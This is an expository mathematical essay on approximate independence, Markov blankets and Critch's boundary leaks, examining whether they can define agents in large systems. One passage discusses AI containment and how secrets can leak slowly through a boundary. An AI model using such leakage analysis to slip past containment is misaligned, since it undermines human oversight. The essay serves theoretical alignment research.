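# Approximate independence between subsystems, and whether its criteria hold in very large systems

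## What it means for subsystems to be approximately independent

Two parts of a system are statistically independent when knowing the state of one does not help predict the state of the other. Statisticians use independence to split large problems into smaller ones. Some researchers in theoretical biology and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) also use it to define the boundaries between agents. They propose that a group of variables counts as a separate agent or optimizer if it is independent of everything else once an observer knows what crosses its boundary.

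Real systems almost never meet that condition exactly, so anyone applying it has to decide how much dependence to tolerate.

A system consists of N variables, called components, such as neurons in a brain, cells on a grid, or features inside a neural network. A subsystem is a group of components that someone proposes to treat as one unit. The leak is the dependence that remains where a criterion requires none, and the threshold, ε, is the largest leak at which two subsystems still count as independent.

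### One optimizer or two

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so when something perturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom even if someone nudges it. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not qualify either, because the target set is no smaller than the basin and a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

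Flint's definition covers the whole system, including both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it works on. An observer can sometimes tell these apart, as with a robot that moves a vase. But Flint finds no such division in a tree, which reliably grows towards its full size even after someone cuts it at the trunk. He thinks the question "which part is the optimizer?" often has no answer. We can still ask whether a large system that moves towards its targets contains one optimizing system or several.

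Vika Krakovna and Ramana Kumar ran into this problem in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, where they tried to make Flint's ideas precise in a toy world. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns, called eaters, absorb certain small travelling patterns that hit them and then recover their shape, a bit like the ball returning to the bottom of the valley. Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, since a few stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. They then noticed that any finite pattern would qualify by this standard.

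In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that independence might be what was missing. If an eater is in one place and a single live cell is far away, the cell dies before any effect could travel between them, so the reader counted them as two independent optimizing systems. The same applies to humans active on Earth and two planets 20 light-years away that will collide within 20 years. The reader added that the union of two independent optimizing systems is itself an optimizing system, though not an interesting one.

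The union of two separate systems always passes Flint's test. Suppose each system has a target set one thousandth the size of its basin. The joint target set is then one millionth the size of the joint basin. If a smaller target relative to the basin means stronger optimization, the pair looks like a better optimizer than either system alone, even though nothing connects them. Flint's test therefore cannot identify them as two separate optimizers. *Defining optimization* raises a related worry, that most definitions of optimization count any system with an attractor as an optimizer, including extremely simple systems that nobody finds interesting.

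In the reader's examples, distance alone made the subsystems approximately independent. Two processes inside one brain or neural network constantly exchange signals, so an observer needs a measure of how much they share to judge whether they are approximately independent.

### Measuring dependence in bits

The usual measures come from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

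H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

It equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Take two subsystems of one bit each, where X is a fair coin and Y agrees with X nine times in ten. The four joint probabilities are:

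| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If two fair bits X and Y agree 90% of the time, their joint entropy is 2 × 0.45 × 1.152 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.322, or 1.469 bits. Since H(X) = H(Y) = 1 bit, their mutual information is 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y once the observer knows a third variable Z, averaged over the values of Z. Suppose X and Y never influence each other, and each is a copy of a fair bit Z with an error rate of about 5.3%. They still agree 90% of the time, because they agree whenever both copies are right or both are wrong, so the table and the 0.531 bits of mutual information are unchanged. But once Z is known, the remaining errors are independent, and I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Similarly, in the Game of Life case, two patterns out of causal contact can still share information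 if a common past produced both.

Conditioning can also create dependence. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, give the example of two independent fair bits, U₁ and U₂, and a third bit R that equals 1 when exactly one of them does. Neither U₁ nor U₂ alone carries any information about R, but together they determine it. The chain rule, which *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) uses to separate what an agent's action adds to a prediction from what its observation already supplied, keeps the books here:

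I(U₁,U₂;R) = I(U₁;R) + I(U₂;R|U₁) = 0 + 1

Someone who checked these three bits in pairs would conclude that they were independent.

Total correlation measures the overall dependence among two or more components. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole. With two components it equals the mutual information, which is 0.531 bits in the table above. For U₁, U₂ and R it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, none of which shows up in the pairwise check.

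Most proposals about agents rely on the last definition. A Markov blanket, a term coined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables that makes the inside of a subsystem conditionally independent of the outside, so that I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. As *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes, some authors call any such set a blanket and reserve "Markov boundary" for the smallest one. In the copying example, Z is a blanket between X and Y.

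Blankets do not determine how many agents there are. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents, each with its own blanket, that interact with each other and with a shared environment. The blanket variables that face the environment form a blanket around the pair, and those that carry signals between the agents become part of the pair's interior. One can therefore describe the same variables as two agents or as one collective agent, and both descriptions have proper blankets. An observer could add a rule, such as splitting the pair whenever the leak between its halves is below ε, but the number of agents would then depend on ε.

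### Why exact independence is exceptional

An agent cannot be fully independent of its environment, because it has to perceive and act. LuValle and colleagues calculate how much information must pass between the two in a simple task. The environment produces a fair random bit, which a controller must match. The bit can affect the controller's response only through a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, in that order. If the controller errs at a rate e below one half, at least 1 − h(e) bits must cross each of these three links, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. An error rate of 10% requires at least 0.531 bits at every link, the same figure as in the table and for the same reason.

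The bound holds only for this task, and its converse fails. LuValle and colleagues also built two controllers with the same amount of information at every link. One succeeded 78.8% of the time, and the other, which inverted its action, succeeded 21.2% of the time. The number of bits crossing a boundary therefore doesn't show whether those bits help the agent.

So the most one can require is conditional independence: the environment may affect the agent, but only through the boundary. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) makes this an explicit condition, that the boundary be selectively permeable, and treats finding the boundary as a search problem. Conditional independence is still a great deal to ask. To see why, go back to two bits. They are independent only if

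p₀₀ × p₁₁ = p₀₁ × p₁₀

where p₀₁ is the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1, and so on. In the table the left side is 0.2025 and the right side 0.0025. Four probabilities that sum to one leave three free numbers, so the possible distributions fill a solid region in three dimensions. Those that satisfy the equation form a curved surface inside it, and a surface has no volume. Pick a distribution at random from the solid and the chance of landing on the surface is zero. Start on the surface, change the probabilities slightly, and almost every direction leads off it.

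With m bits inside, n bits outside and k bits in the blanket, conditional independence imposes 2ᵏ(2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) separate equations, so their number grows quickly as bits are added. With ten bits in each part, there are 1,071,645,696 equations on a distribution with 1,073,741,823 free parameters.

Two subsystems can slightly violate the equation for exact independence and still share very little information. If two fair bits agree 51% of the time instead of 50%, they share about 0.0003 bits. For fair bits that agree with probability (1 + δ)/2, the mutual information is roughly 0.72δ² when δ is small, so it shrinks faster than δ. This is the main reason to hope that an approximate criterion could work where the exact one fails.

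The counting argument treats systems as if they were drawn at random, but real systems are not. Cutting a wire can satisfy many of these equations at once, and so can a law of physics under which influence travels at a finite speed. This is why exact independence does occur in designed systems and toy worlds. But a missing wire produces less independence than one might expect.

Much of the evidence on this comes from a dispute about the free energy principle, which holds that any self-organizing system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined about the simplest systems to which the theory could apply, linear ones with noise and weak coupling. In the theory, the inside and outside of a system interact only through sensory and active states.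 The paper found that this arrangement produced a Markov blanket only in a very narrow range of parameters, where perception and action are symmetric in a way that would be highly unusual for a living thing.

Inside and outside remain correlated given the boundary's present state because both have responded to its earlier states, which the present state no longer records. A reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), works out when missing connections do give conditional independence, in both linear and nonlinear systems. This link is stronger if the circulating part of the flow between any two states does not depend on the other states. Both sides of the debate seem to accept that identifying a Markov blanket from a wiring diagram requires further assumptions.

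### Critch's approximate directed Markov blanket

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gives a definition that avoids the memory problem and allows for approximation. It defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, called the viscera, from everything else. Critch's examples of boundaries include cell membranes, fences and national borders. The boundary has an active part, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part, which the environment mainly controls. The boundary and viscera together must also carry out a decision-making process that maintains all of these properties.

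Write V for the viscera, A for the active boundary, P for the passive boundary and E for the environment, with a subscript for the time step. Critch defines two leaks:

Infiltration = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

"Agg" stands for some way of combining the values from all the time steps into one. Infiltration measures how much the environment contributes to the next state of the viscera and active boundary beyond what their own present state and the passive boundary supply. Radiation that passes through the skull and flips something in the brain is infiltration, but light that reaches the brain through the eye is not, because it came in through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the same process in the opposite direction, as when someone reads a thought directly off the brain. *Formalizing «Boundaries»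 with Markov blankets* gives a plainer account of the same idea and connects exfiltration with privacy.

Both formulas condition on the full present state of one side, so a shared history does not by itself make either quantity positive. If the next state of the viscera and active boundary depends only on V, A, P and fresh independent noise, infiltration is exactly zero, even when V and E are strongly correlated at every moment.

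Infiltration also limits how well an observer can predict the system while ignoring the environment. Critch imagines an observer who uses a decision rule, a function from the present V, A and P to probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule ignores the environment, so it can be perfect only if infiltration is zero. One of the two scores Critch suggests for the observer's errors is average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts the extra bits of surprise from using the wrong probabilities. Under this score, the best possible rule has an error exactly equal to the infiltration at that step. If infiltration is 0.01 bits per step, treating the system as a self-contained decision-maker reduces predictive accuracy by 0.01 bits per step.

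The Game of Life shows two weaknesses in the definition. Any large enough square patch of the board can be divided into its outermost ring of cells, P, the next ring, A, and everything further in, V. Cells in A and V have no neighbours in E, and cells in P and E have none in V. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore exactly zero, whether the patch holds an eater or random debris. Small leaks alone do not identify agents, so the definition has to rely on its requirement about self-perpetuating decisions, which is much harder to measure.

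If one time step covers two generations of the game, influence can travel two cells per step. The environment then reaches A directly, and infiltration becomes positive for almost any random starting board, even though the patch hasn't changed. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for the resolution of time steps but does not think it crucial. For a criterion with a numerical threshold, it seems crucial to measure every system at a stated resolution, because here the choice of resolution determines whether there is any infiltration.

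The leak also depends on which histories the observer considers possible. If the only possible history is a single known pattern crossing an otherwise empty board, every entropy is zero and every boundary is perfect. A boundary is therefore meaningful only relative to a range of circumstances that could have tested it, and someone has to choose that range. Agents that move are also hard to define by location. An animal that flees when it sees a predator occupies different places in different histories, so no fixed list of locations is its inside. Critch's variables avoid this problem formally because they can be any features of the world, but whoever specifies those features must already know how to find the animal.

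Scott Garrabrant, who has developed his own formal account of agents and environments, agreed in the comments on Critch's post that a boundary only partially separates inside from outside. But he doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive parts, because it may have parts that both sides control and parts that neither controls.

### How to combine leaks over time

Critch leaves the aggregation rule open. He mentions an average, a discounted average and a maximum, and the definition doesn't rule out a sum. The choice can reverse which of two subsystems counts as more independent. Suppose an observer follows two subsystems for 10,000 steps. One leaks 0.001 bits at every step, and the other leaks one bit at a single step and nothing at the others. The first leaks more by sum or average, but the second leaks more by maximum.

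| | Sum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady leak | 10 bits | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Single burst | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |

With a threshold of 0.01 bits, both subsystems pass on the average and fail on the sum. On the maximum, the subsystem with the steady leak passes and the one with the burst fails. The observer might reasonably use a looser threshold for the sum, because totals are larger. If that threshold is 5 bits, the subsystem with the steady leak fails on the sum and the one with the burst passes, which is the opposite of the result on the maximum.

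The rules diverge further as the observation period grows. Over 20,000 steps, the steady leak sums to 20 bits, while the average for the burst halves. The average for any single breach approaches zero as more steps are observed. A discounted average depends on when the breach occurs. If each step counts 1% less than the one before and the weights sum to one, a one-bit burst at the start contributes 0.01 bits, and the same burst 500 steps later contributes less than 0.0001.

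My own sense of the matter aside, no rule is right for every purpose.

An observer who wants to predict a subsystem on a typical step can use the average. Critch also hopes to apply boundaries to containment, the problem of keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through approved channels. A single large breach may be all that matters there, which favours the maximum. If a secret leaks out a fraction of a bit at a time, the leak shows up only in the sum.

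Critch does not say how small a leak must be to count as approximately zero. Others have since included a tolerance in the definition, as in a program that searches for agents using an "ε-blanket". But a tolerance is of little use unless we know how leaks combine over time and across the many pairs of components in a large system, where thousands of negligible dependences might add up to a large one. An observer also has to estimate the leak from limited data, and it is unclear how many observations it takes to distinguish a leak just below ε from one just above it. Even a threshold that works well for ten components may be impossible to meet with ten billion, or so loose that every candidate subsystem meets it.

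## How small dependences add up across many components

Even if an observer finds that every dependence tested in a large system is below a threshold ε, whether the whole system is close to independent depends on which dependences were tested. If the components are put in order and each shares at most ε of information with all the earlier ones taken together, the total dependence grows at most in proportion to the number of components, N. If the observer tested only pairs of components, the total can be far smaller or far larger than the sum of the pairwise dependences.

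### The chain-rule bound

To see what total correlation consists of, put the components in any order and build up the entropy of the whole one component at a time:

H(X₁,…,X_N) = H(X₁) + H(X₂|X₁) + … + H(X_N|X₁,…,X_{N−1})

Here H(X₂|X₁) is the uncertainty that remains about X₂ once the observer knows X₁. Now subtract this from the sum of the separate entropies to get total correlation. The first component cancels. Each later one leaves its own entropy minus its entropy given everything before it, which is the mutual information between the two:

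TC = I(X₂;X₁) + I(X₃;X₁,X₂) + … + I(X_N;X₁,…,X_{N−1})

There are N − 1 terms, so if none of them exceeds ε, total correlation is at most (N − 1)ε. Reordering the components changes the individual terms but not their sum. The same formula works for subsystems if each Xᵢ stands for a group of components. A coarser partition has fewer terms, but each can be larger, because a big subsystem can share more information with the rest than a single component.

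Some systems reach the bound exactly. One example is a row of fair bits in which each bit agrees with the one before it 51% of the time and depends on earlier bits only through that one. Each term is about 0.0003 bits, so the total correlation is about 2.9 bits for a row with 10,000 links and 2.9 million bits for a row with ten billion.

### From bits to a distance between distributions

It is hard to say whether 2.9 bits is a lot for a system of 10,001 components. A more concrete measure is the total variation distance, d, between the system's actual distribution and the one it would have if its components were independent but kept their individual probabilities. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If an observer sees a single state of the whole system, and the two distributions are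 equally likely to have produced it, the observer can guess which one did with at most a (1 + d)/2 probability of being right.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the distance in terms of total correlation in bits:

d ≤ √(0.35 × TC) ≤ √(0.35 × (N − 1)ε)

To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, (N − 1)ε must stay below about 0.029 bits. That allows an ε of about 0.003 bits with ten components, 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits with a million, and 3 × 10⁻¹² bits with ten billion. To guarantee any fixed distance, the threshold ε must shrink roughly as 1/N.

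Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit, and some real systems stay close to independence under a much looser threshold than 1/N, but the row of bits does need the 1/N rule. If the bits were independent, checking whether each pair of neighbours agrees would be like tossing a fair coin. In the actual row, it is like tossing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. After 100 links, the distance between the two cases is 0.08, against a limit of 0.10 from Pinsker's inequality, and the best observer guesses correctly which case they are seeing 54% of the time. After 10,000 links, the distance is about 0.68 and the observer is right 84% of the time, although each link is as weak as before.

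A weaker criterion requires only that total correlation per component stay small. A fixed ε satisfies it, but the criterion can then count a system as nearly independent even when a single observation of the whole system is enough to show that it isn't. All of this also assumes that the terms in the chain stay below ε as components are added, which is plausible only if the total influence each component receives from the others is limited.

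### Summing over pairs

The later terms in the chain rule are difficult to estimate because each compares one component with a very large group, so observers usually test pairs instead. When correlations are weak, a simple approximation relates the pairwise results to the dependence in the whole system.

Azhar and Bialek (2010), in *When are correlations strong?*, expand the entropy of a system of two-valued components in powers of the correlations between them. Among all the distributions that fit the observed averages and pair correlations, they use the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further structure. For fair bits, let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation coefficient of a pair, which is twice the probability of agreement minus one. The first terms of the expansion then give, in bits:

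TC ≈ 0.72 × Σ over pairs of Cᵢⱼ² − 1.44 × Σ over triangles of CᵢⱼCⱼₖCᵢₖ + …

*Small-correlation expansions for the inverse Ising problem* (2008) has the same two leading sums. The first is the total mutual information of all pairs, since two fair bits with a weak correlation C share about 0.72C² bits. The second corrects for double counting. If A tends to agree with B, and B with C, those tendencies already imply some of the agreement between A and C, so adding the three pairs counts it twice.

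A system of N components has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a dependence of ε, the sum over all pairs is about εN²/2, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the total.

The sum of the information shared by each pair can't keep approximating the total correlation as components are added. Suppose every pair of fair bits shares 0.001 bits of information, so that the two agree 51.9% of the time. With 2,001 components there are 2,001,000 pairs, and the sum is 2,001 bits. That is also the entropy the components would have if they were fully independent. If the total correlation were that large, the whole system would have zero entropy and only one possible state, which is impossible when each component is a fair bit. The approximation must therefore fail somewhere below 2,001 components.

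The pair sum fails much earlier. The correlation coefficient here is about 0.037. With ten components, the triangle correction is already 20% of the pair sum, and at about 42 components the two are equal. The pair sum is reliable only when N times C is well below one, so a weak correlation isn't enough by itself. Azhar and Bialek reached the same conclusion about recordings from retinal neurons, where the leading terms failed even though the pair correlations were weak.

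For example, suppose Z is a hidden fair bit and each component is a noisy copy of Z that matches it 59.6% of the time, with independent errors. Any two components then share 0.001 bits of mutual information.

| Components | Sum over pairs | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 bits | 0.038 bits |
| 100 | 4.95 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 2,001 | 2,001 bits | 53 bits |

The chain rule explains the difference. Each component shares only 0.027 bits of information with Z, and it can't share more than that with all the earlier components combined, because only Z connects them. The terms in the chain therefore start at 0.001 bits and rise towards 0.027 as the earlier components together provide more information about Z. Once the terms level off, total correlation grows in proportion to N.

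The gap is even wider for an observer who wants to know whether such a system is one unit or two. If the 2,001 components are divided into groups of 1,000 and 1,001, the leaks of pairs with one component in each group add up to 1,001 bits, but the two groups share only about one bit, the value of Z. An observer who relied on the pair sum would greatly overestimate how much the groups depend on each other.

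Pairwise dependences set a lower bound on total correlation. Each component after the first shares at least as much information with all the earlier ones together as it does with the first alone, so if every pair shares ε bits, total correlation is at least (N − 1)ε. For the system of 2,001 components, this bound is 2 bits. Quadratic growth is a good approximation only while the pairwise dependences are weak and N is modest.

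### Dependence that pairs don't show

The pair sum can also be much too small. For example, a system could have one component for each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of ten independent fair bits. Each component is the parity of its subset, which is 1 if an odd number of the subset's bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Ten independent fair bits have 1,023 nonempty subsets, and the parity of each subset is itself a fair bit. Any two of these parities are exactly independent, because at least one of the ten bits belongs to only one of the two subsets, and that bit makes its subset's parity equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other parity is. All 522,753 pairs therefore have a leak of zero and pass any test of independence at any threshold. But the ten bits determine the whole system, so its entropy is only 10 bits, while the separate entropies add up to 1,023 bits. The total correlation is the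 difference, 1,013 bits.

The construction extends the case of three bits in which the third records whether the first two differ. *On closeness to k-wise uniformity* (O'Donnell and Zhao, 2018) traces the construction to work by the statistician C. R. Rao in 1947.

Checking components in pairs is just as misleading about subsystems. However the 1,023 parities are divided into groups of 511 and 512, the larger group determines all ten original bits, and the smaller one carries at least nine bits of information about them. The two groups therefore share nine or ten bits, even though no component in one group gives any information about any single component in the other. They are more strongly dependent than the two groups of copies of Z, which shared only one bit although every pair across the division leaked.

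Testing triples would reveal the dependence in this system, though not quickly if the observer picked them at random. Any two parities determine exactly one of the other 1,021, so only one triple in 1,021 shows any dependence. Testing triples would find nothing if the system had only the 512 parities of subsets with an odd number of members. Any three of those are independent, but the total correlation is 502 bits.

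The same is possible for larger groups. A distribution of fair bits is k-wise independent if the bits in every group of k are fully independent of one another. Alon, Goldreich and Mansour (2003) recall in *Almost k-wise independence versus k-wise independence* that N bits with this property can be generated from a number of random bits proportional to k log N. So for any fixed k, an observer could test every group of k components in a very large system and find no dependence, even though the system's actual entropy is only a small fraction of its apparent entropy.

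One can check whether brains or trained networks contain structure like these parities by splitting total correlation into a part that comes from pairs, a part that comes from triples, and so on. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues do this in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. *Network information and connected correlations* also uses this decomposition for the information that a network carries about outside signals. For the 1,023 parities, the pair part is zero and the triples account for all 1,013 bits, whereas in groups of ten retinal neurons pairs accounted for about 90% of the total. Parity-like structure therefore isn't inevitable, but designed systems such as error-correcting codes contain a good deal of it. An observer who has only looked at pairs has no evidence about whether it is there.

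### Almost k-wise independence

The parities pass a pairwise test perfectly, but a real system would at best pass it approximately, so it matters how much an approximate pass tells us. Ideally, a system in which all small groups look nearly independent would be close to one in which they are exactly independent.

Alon and colleagues measure the dependence in a group of bits by its bias, the probability that the group's parity is 0 minus the probability that it is 1. For two fair bits, the bias equals the correlation coefficient, so a bias of b corresponds to about 0.72b² bits of mutual information. They assume that every group of up to k components has a bias of at most b in either direction, and ask how far the system's distribution can be from the nearest k-wise independent one.

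Their upper limit comes from repairing the groups one at a time. If a group's parity is 0 slightly too often, mix in a small amount of a distribution in which that parity is always 1 and everything else is as random as possible. The right amount is less than b, so the repair moves the distribution by less than b. It leaves every other group either as it was or slightly less biased. Repeating this for every group of up to k components gives

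distance ≤ (number of groups) × b ≤ Nᵏ × b

For 1,000 components and k = 2, there are 500,500 groups, including single components. A distance of at most 0.1 then requires a bias below 0.0000002.

O'Donnell and Zhao repaired all the groups at once and got a tighter limit of eᵏN^(k/2) × b, or about 7.4 × N × b for pairs. For 1,000 components, the permitted bias rises to about 0.000014, which is still only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per pair. They also proved that, for even k, no limit can grow more slowly with N, because some distributions reach that rate. For pairs, these distributions have a distance from pairwise independence proportional to N × b.

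In bits, this condition is stricter than the one from the chain rule. The bias has to shrink as 1/N to hold the distance fixed, and the leak in bits scales as the square of the bias, so the threshold for each pair has to shrink as 1/N², the same scaling as in the pair sum. Meeting this condition gives only a modest guarantee, because the nearest pairwise independent distribution may resemble the system of parities, which has a total correlation of almost N.

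For larger k the results are worse. Alon and colleagues proved that the power of N in the limit has to grow with k, although they had hoped for a fixed power. For even k and any b larger than 2k^(k/2)/N^(k/4−1), some distribution has a bias of at most b in every group of every size, yet lies at a distance of at least one half from every k-wise independent distribution.

Put numbers into this and it is rather startling. With a million components and k = 12, a bias of 0.000006 is large enough for the theorem to apply, which means a leak of less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits in any pair. The proof is a counting argument:

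- Distributions with a bias this small exist on as few as (N/b)² different states, here about 2.8 × 10²², so the entropy of the whole is at most 75 bits out of a possible million.
- A 12-wise independent distribution has to spread itself more thinly. It can't give any single state a probability above kᵏ/N^(k/2), which is about 9 × 10⁻²⁴.
- It therefore gives the 2.8 × 10²² states a combined probability of about a quarter at most, while the first distribution gives them a probability of one.

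Every parity that an observer might test in this system is equally likely to be even or odd, to within a few parts in a million, but the total correlation is more than 999,900 bits.

### When a small leak in the assumptions means a small leak in the conclusion

In a large system, an observer tests only some of the independences that matter and derives the rest by logic, often by drawing a graph of which components depend on which. The derivations are valid when the assumed independences hold exactly. If they hold only approximately, the observer needs to know how much dependence carries over into the conclusion.

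In simple cases it inherits no more than the sum. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C. The chain rule gives the approximate version in one line:

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

If two assumed leaks are 0.001 bits each, the derived leak is at most 0.002 bits. This bound is the sum of the assumed leaks multiplied by the approximation factor, which here is one.

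*Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (Kenig, 2021) proves that the factor is also one for a large and useful class of derivations, those that use d-separation in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph with no directed loops, in which arrows run to each component from its parents, usually read as its direct causes. The network assumes that each component is independent of all the other earlier ones given its parents. The d-separation procedure then finds further independences by checking whether the known variables block every path between two groups. The leak in any independence derived this way is at most the sum of the leaks in the assumptions.

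With N components and a leak of at most ε in each assumption, a derived leak is at most (N − 1)ε, since the first component has nothing before it. This is the chain-rule bound again, and Kenig uses the chain rule to show that some networks reach it. The bound is about as good as one could hope for, but it still grows with N. It also grows with time if the network lists every component afresh at each time step, because each step adds N more assumptions. Critch left open how to combine infiltration over time. A guarantee of this kind depends on the sum of the leaks, so a small average leak is reassuring only if it is still small when multiplied by the number of steps.

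Other kinds of assumption give weaker guarantees. *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Kenig, 2023) considers assumptions that condition on nothing and assumptions that mention every variable in the system. In both cases, the leak in the conclusion is at most the sum of the assumed leaks multiplied by the number of components in the smaller of the conclusion's two groups, a number that can reach N/2. For two groups of 500, this factor is 500, compared with 250,000 in earlier proofs.

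Outside these classes, guarantees soon become useless in practice. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, showed that a finite factor exists for every derivation that uses only the basic inequalities of entropy, but the general upper limit they could prove for N components is (2ᴺ)!, which is already about 21 trillion for four components. The true factor may be much smaller, though they give a case in which it must be at least three.

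Some valid derivations have no finite factor at all. Kenig and Suciu's example has four variables and four assumptions: C and D are independent given A, C and D are independent given B, A and B are independent, and B and C are independent given D. Whenever these hold exactly, C and D are independent. Now consider this distribution, where s is a small probability:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
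| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − s |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − s |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | s |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | s |

The first three assumptions hold exactly and the fourth almost holds. With s = 0.01, the leak in the fourth is 0.00029 bits, while C and D share 0.0098 bits, about 34 times as much. With s = 0.001, the ratio is about 346. Tightening the threshold increases the ratio because the leak shrinks as s², while the information C and D share shrinks only as s.

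Kenig and Suciu showed that, in the general case, every valid derivation still has an approximate version if one adds an error term equal to a small constant times the entropy of the whole system. The constant can be as small as one likes, but a smaller constant may require multiplying the assumed leaks by a larger factor. The entropy of the whole system usually grows with N, so the constant has to shrink to keep the error term from growing, and the factor may have to increase as a result.

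The failure that matters most for finding agents involves undirected graphs. These are commonly built by connecting two components unless they are independent given all the others. If removing a set of components cuts the graph in two, one concludes that the set is a Markov blanket between the two sides. This conclusion depends on the intersection axiom: if A is independent of B given C, and of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. The axiom holds when every combination of values has positive probability. Kenig proved in 2023 that, even then, the axiom has no finite approximation factor.

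The counterexample relies on redundancy. Take three fair bits, A, B and C, that all agree 99.4% of the time, with each of the other six combinations occurring 0.1% of the time. Once the observer knows C, learning B adds only 0.013 bits of information about A, because B is nearly a copy of C. This leak is the same size with B and C exchanged. But A shares 0.975 bits of information with B and C together. If the six rare combinations become a thousand times rarer, each leak falls to 0.00003 bits, and the shared information rises to almost exactly one bit.

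An observer with a threshold of 0.02 bits would leave A unconnected to B and C in the graph and treat it as a separate unit, even though either B or C alone predicts A's value almost perfectly. Adding more copies of the same signal doesn't fix this, because each copy makes the others look redundant. A large system that stores or transmits the same information in many places could therefore appear to have many boundaries, and more accurate copies would make those boundaries look clearer.

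## Conditions under which leaks stay bounded as a system grows

In the worst cases above, nothing limits the total influence a component receives from all the others. Several theorems add such a limit by constraining the whole pattern of coupling, rather than each pair separately as a pairwise threshold does. Under these theorems, each component depends noticeably on only part of the system, no matter how many components are added.

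The leak across a boundary of fixed size can stay bounded as a system grows, even when total correlation grows in proportion to N. In the earlier row of bits, the parts on either side of any link share 0.0003 bits of information, whether the row has ten components or ten billion.

### Dobrushin's condition

The mathematician Roland Dobrushin published the best-known limit of this kind around 1970, in work on statistical physics. It uses influence instead of mutual information. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Discrete Product Distributions* (2022) gives the definition. Take two states of the whole system that differ only in component j, and compare the probabilities they imply for component i. The influence of j on i is the largest total variation distance that any such pair of states produces. Dobrushin's condition is that the influences on every component sum to less than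 one:

α = max over i of Σⱼ influence(j → i) < 1

This condition detects dependence through parity, because influence measures the worst-case effect of changing one variable while everything else is held fixed. Suppose R records whether two fair bits U₁ and U₂ differ, and is right 90% of the time. R shares no information with U₁ alone, but the influence of U₁ on R is 0.8.

The number one matters because influence spreads. A change in one component shifts the components it touches, which shift others in turn. The effects that reach a component after k steps sum to at most αᵏ, so all routes together contribute at most

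α + α² + α³ + … = α / (1 − α)

This is 1 when α is 0.5 and 99 when α is 0.99. When α reaches 1, the series has no finite sum and the guarantee no longer holds.

The condition also implies that the effect of the system's starting state fades quickly. The usual proof uses Glauber dynamics, a procedure that repeatedly picks a component at random and redraws it from its probabilities given all the others. Imagine two copies of the system that differ in one component. With probability 1/N the procedure picks that component, and the difference vanishes. Otherwise it may create a new difference elsewhere, with a total probability of at most α/N. Each step therefore multiplies the expected number of differences by at most 1 − (1 − α)/N. *From Coupling to Spectral Independence and Blackbox Comparison with the Down-Up Walk* (2021) gives this rate.

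Strictly, this argument adds up the influences that a component exerts, while Dobrushin's condition adds up those it receives. *On Mixing of Markov Chains* (2021) notes that either sum will do. According to *Perfect sampling of Ising spin glasses with bounding chains* (2026), the number of steps needed to come within a distance d of the true distribution is of order

N / (1 − α) × log(N/d)

Each component is updated about once every N steps, so even a huge system needs only about log(N/d)/(1 − α) rounds of N steps. In an infinite system, the condition guarantees a single equilibrium distribution, so what happens at a very distant edge has no lasting effect on the middle.

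If every component has an influence of 0.01 on every other, each component receives N − 1 influences, so α = 0.01 × (N − 1). The condition holds with 100 components, where α is 0.99, but fails with 101, where α is 1, even though the influence between each pair is still 0.01.

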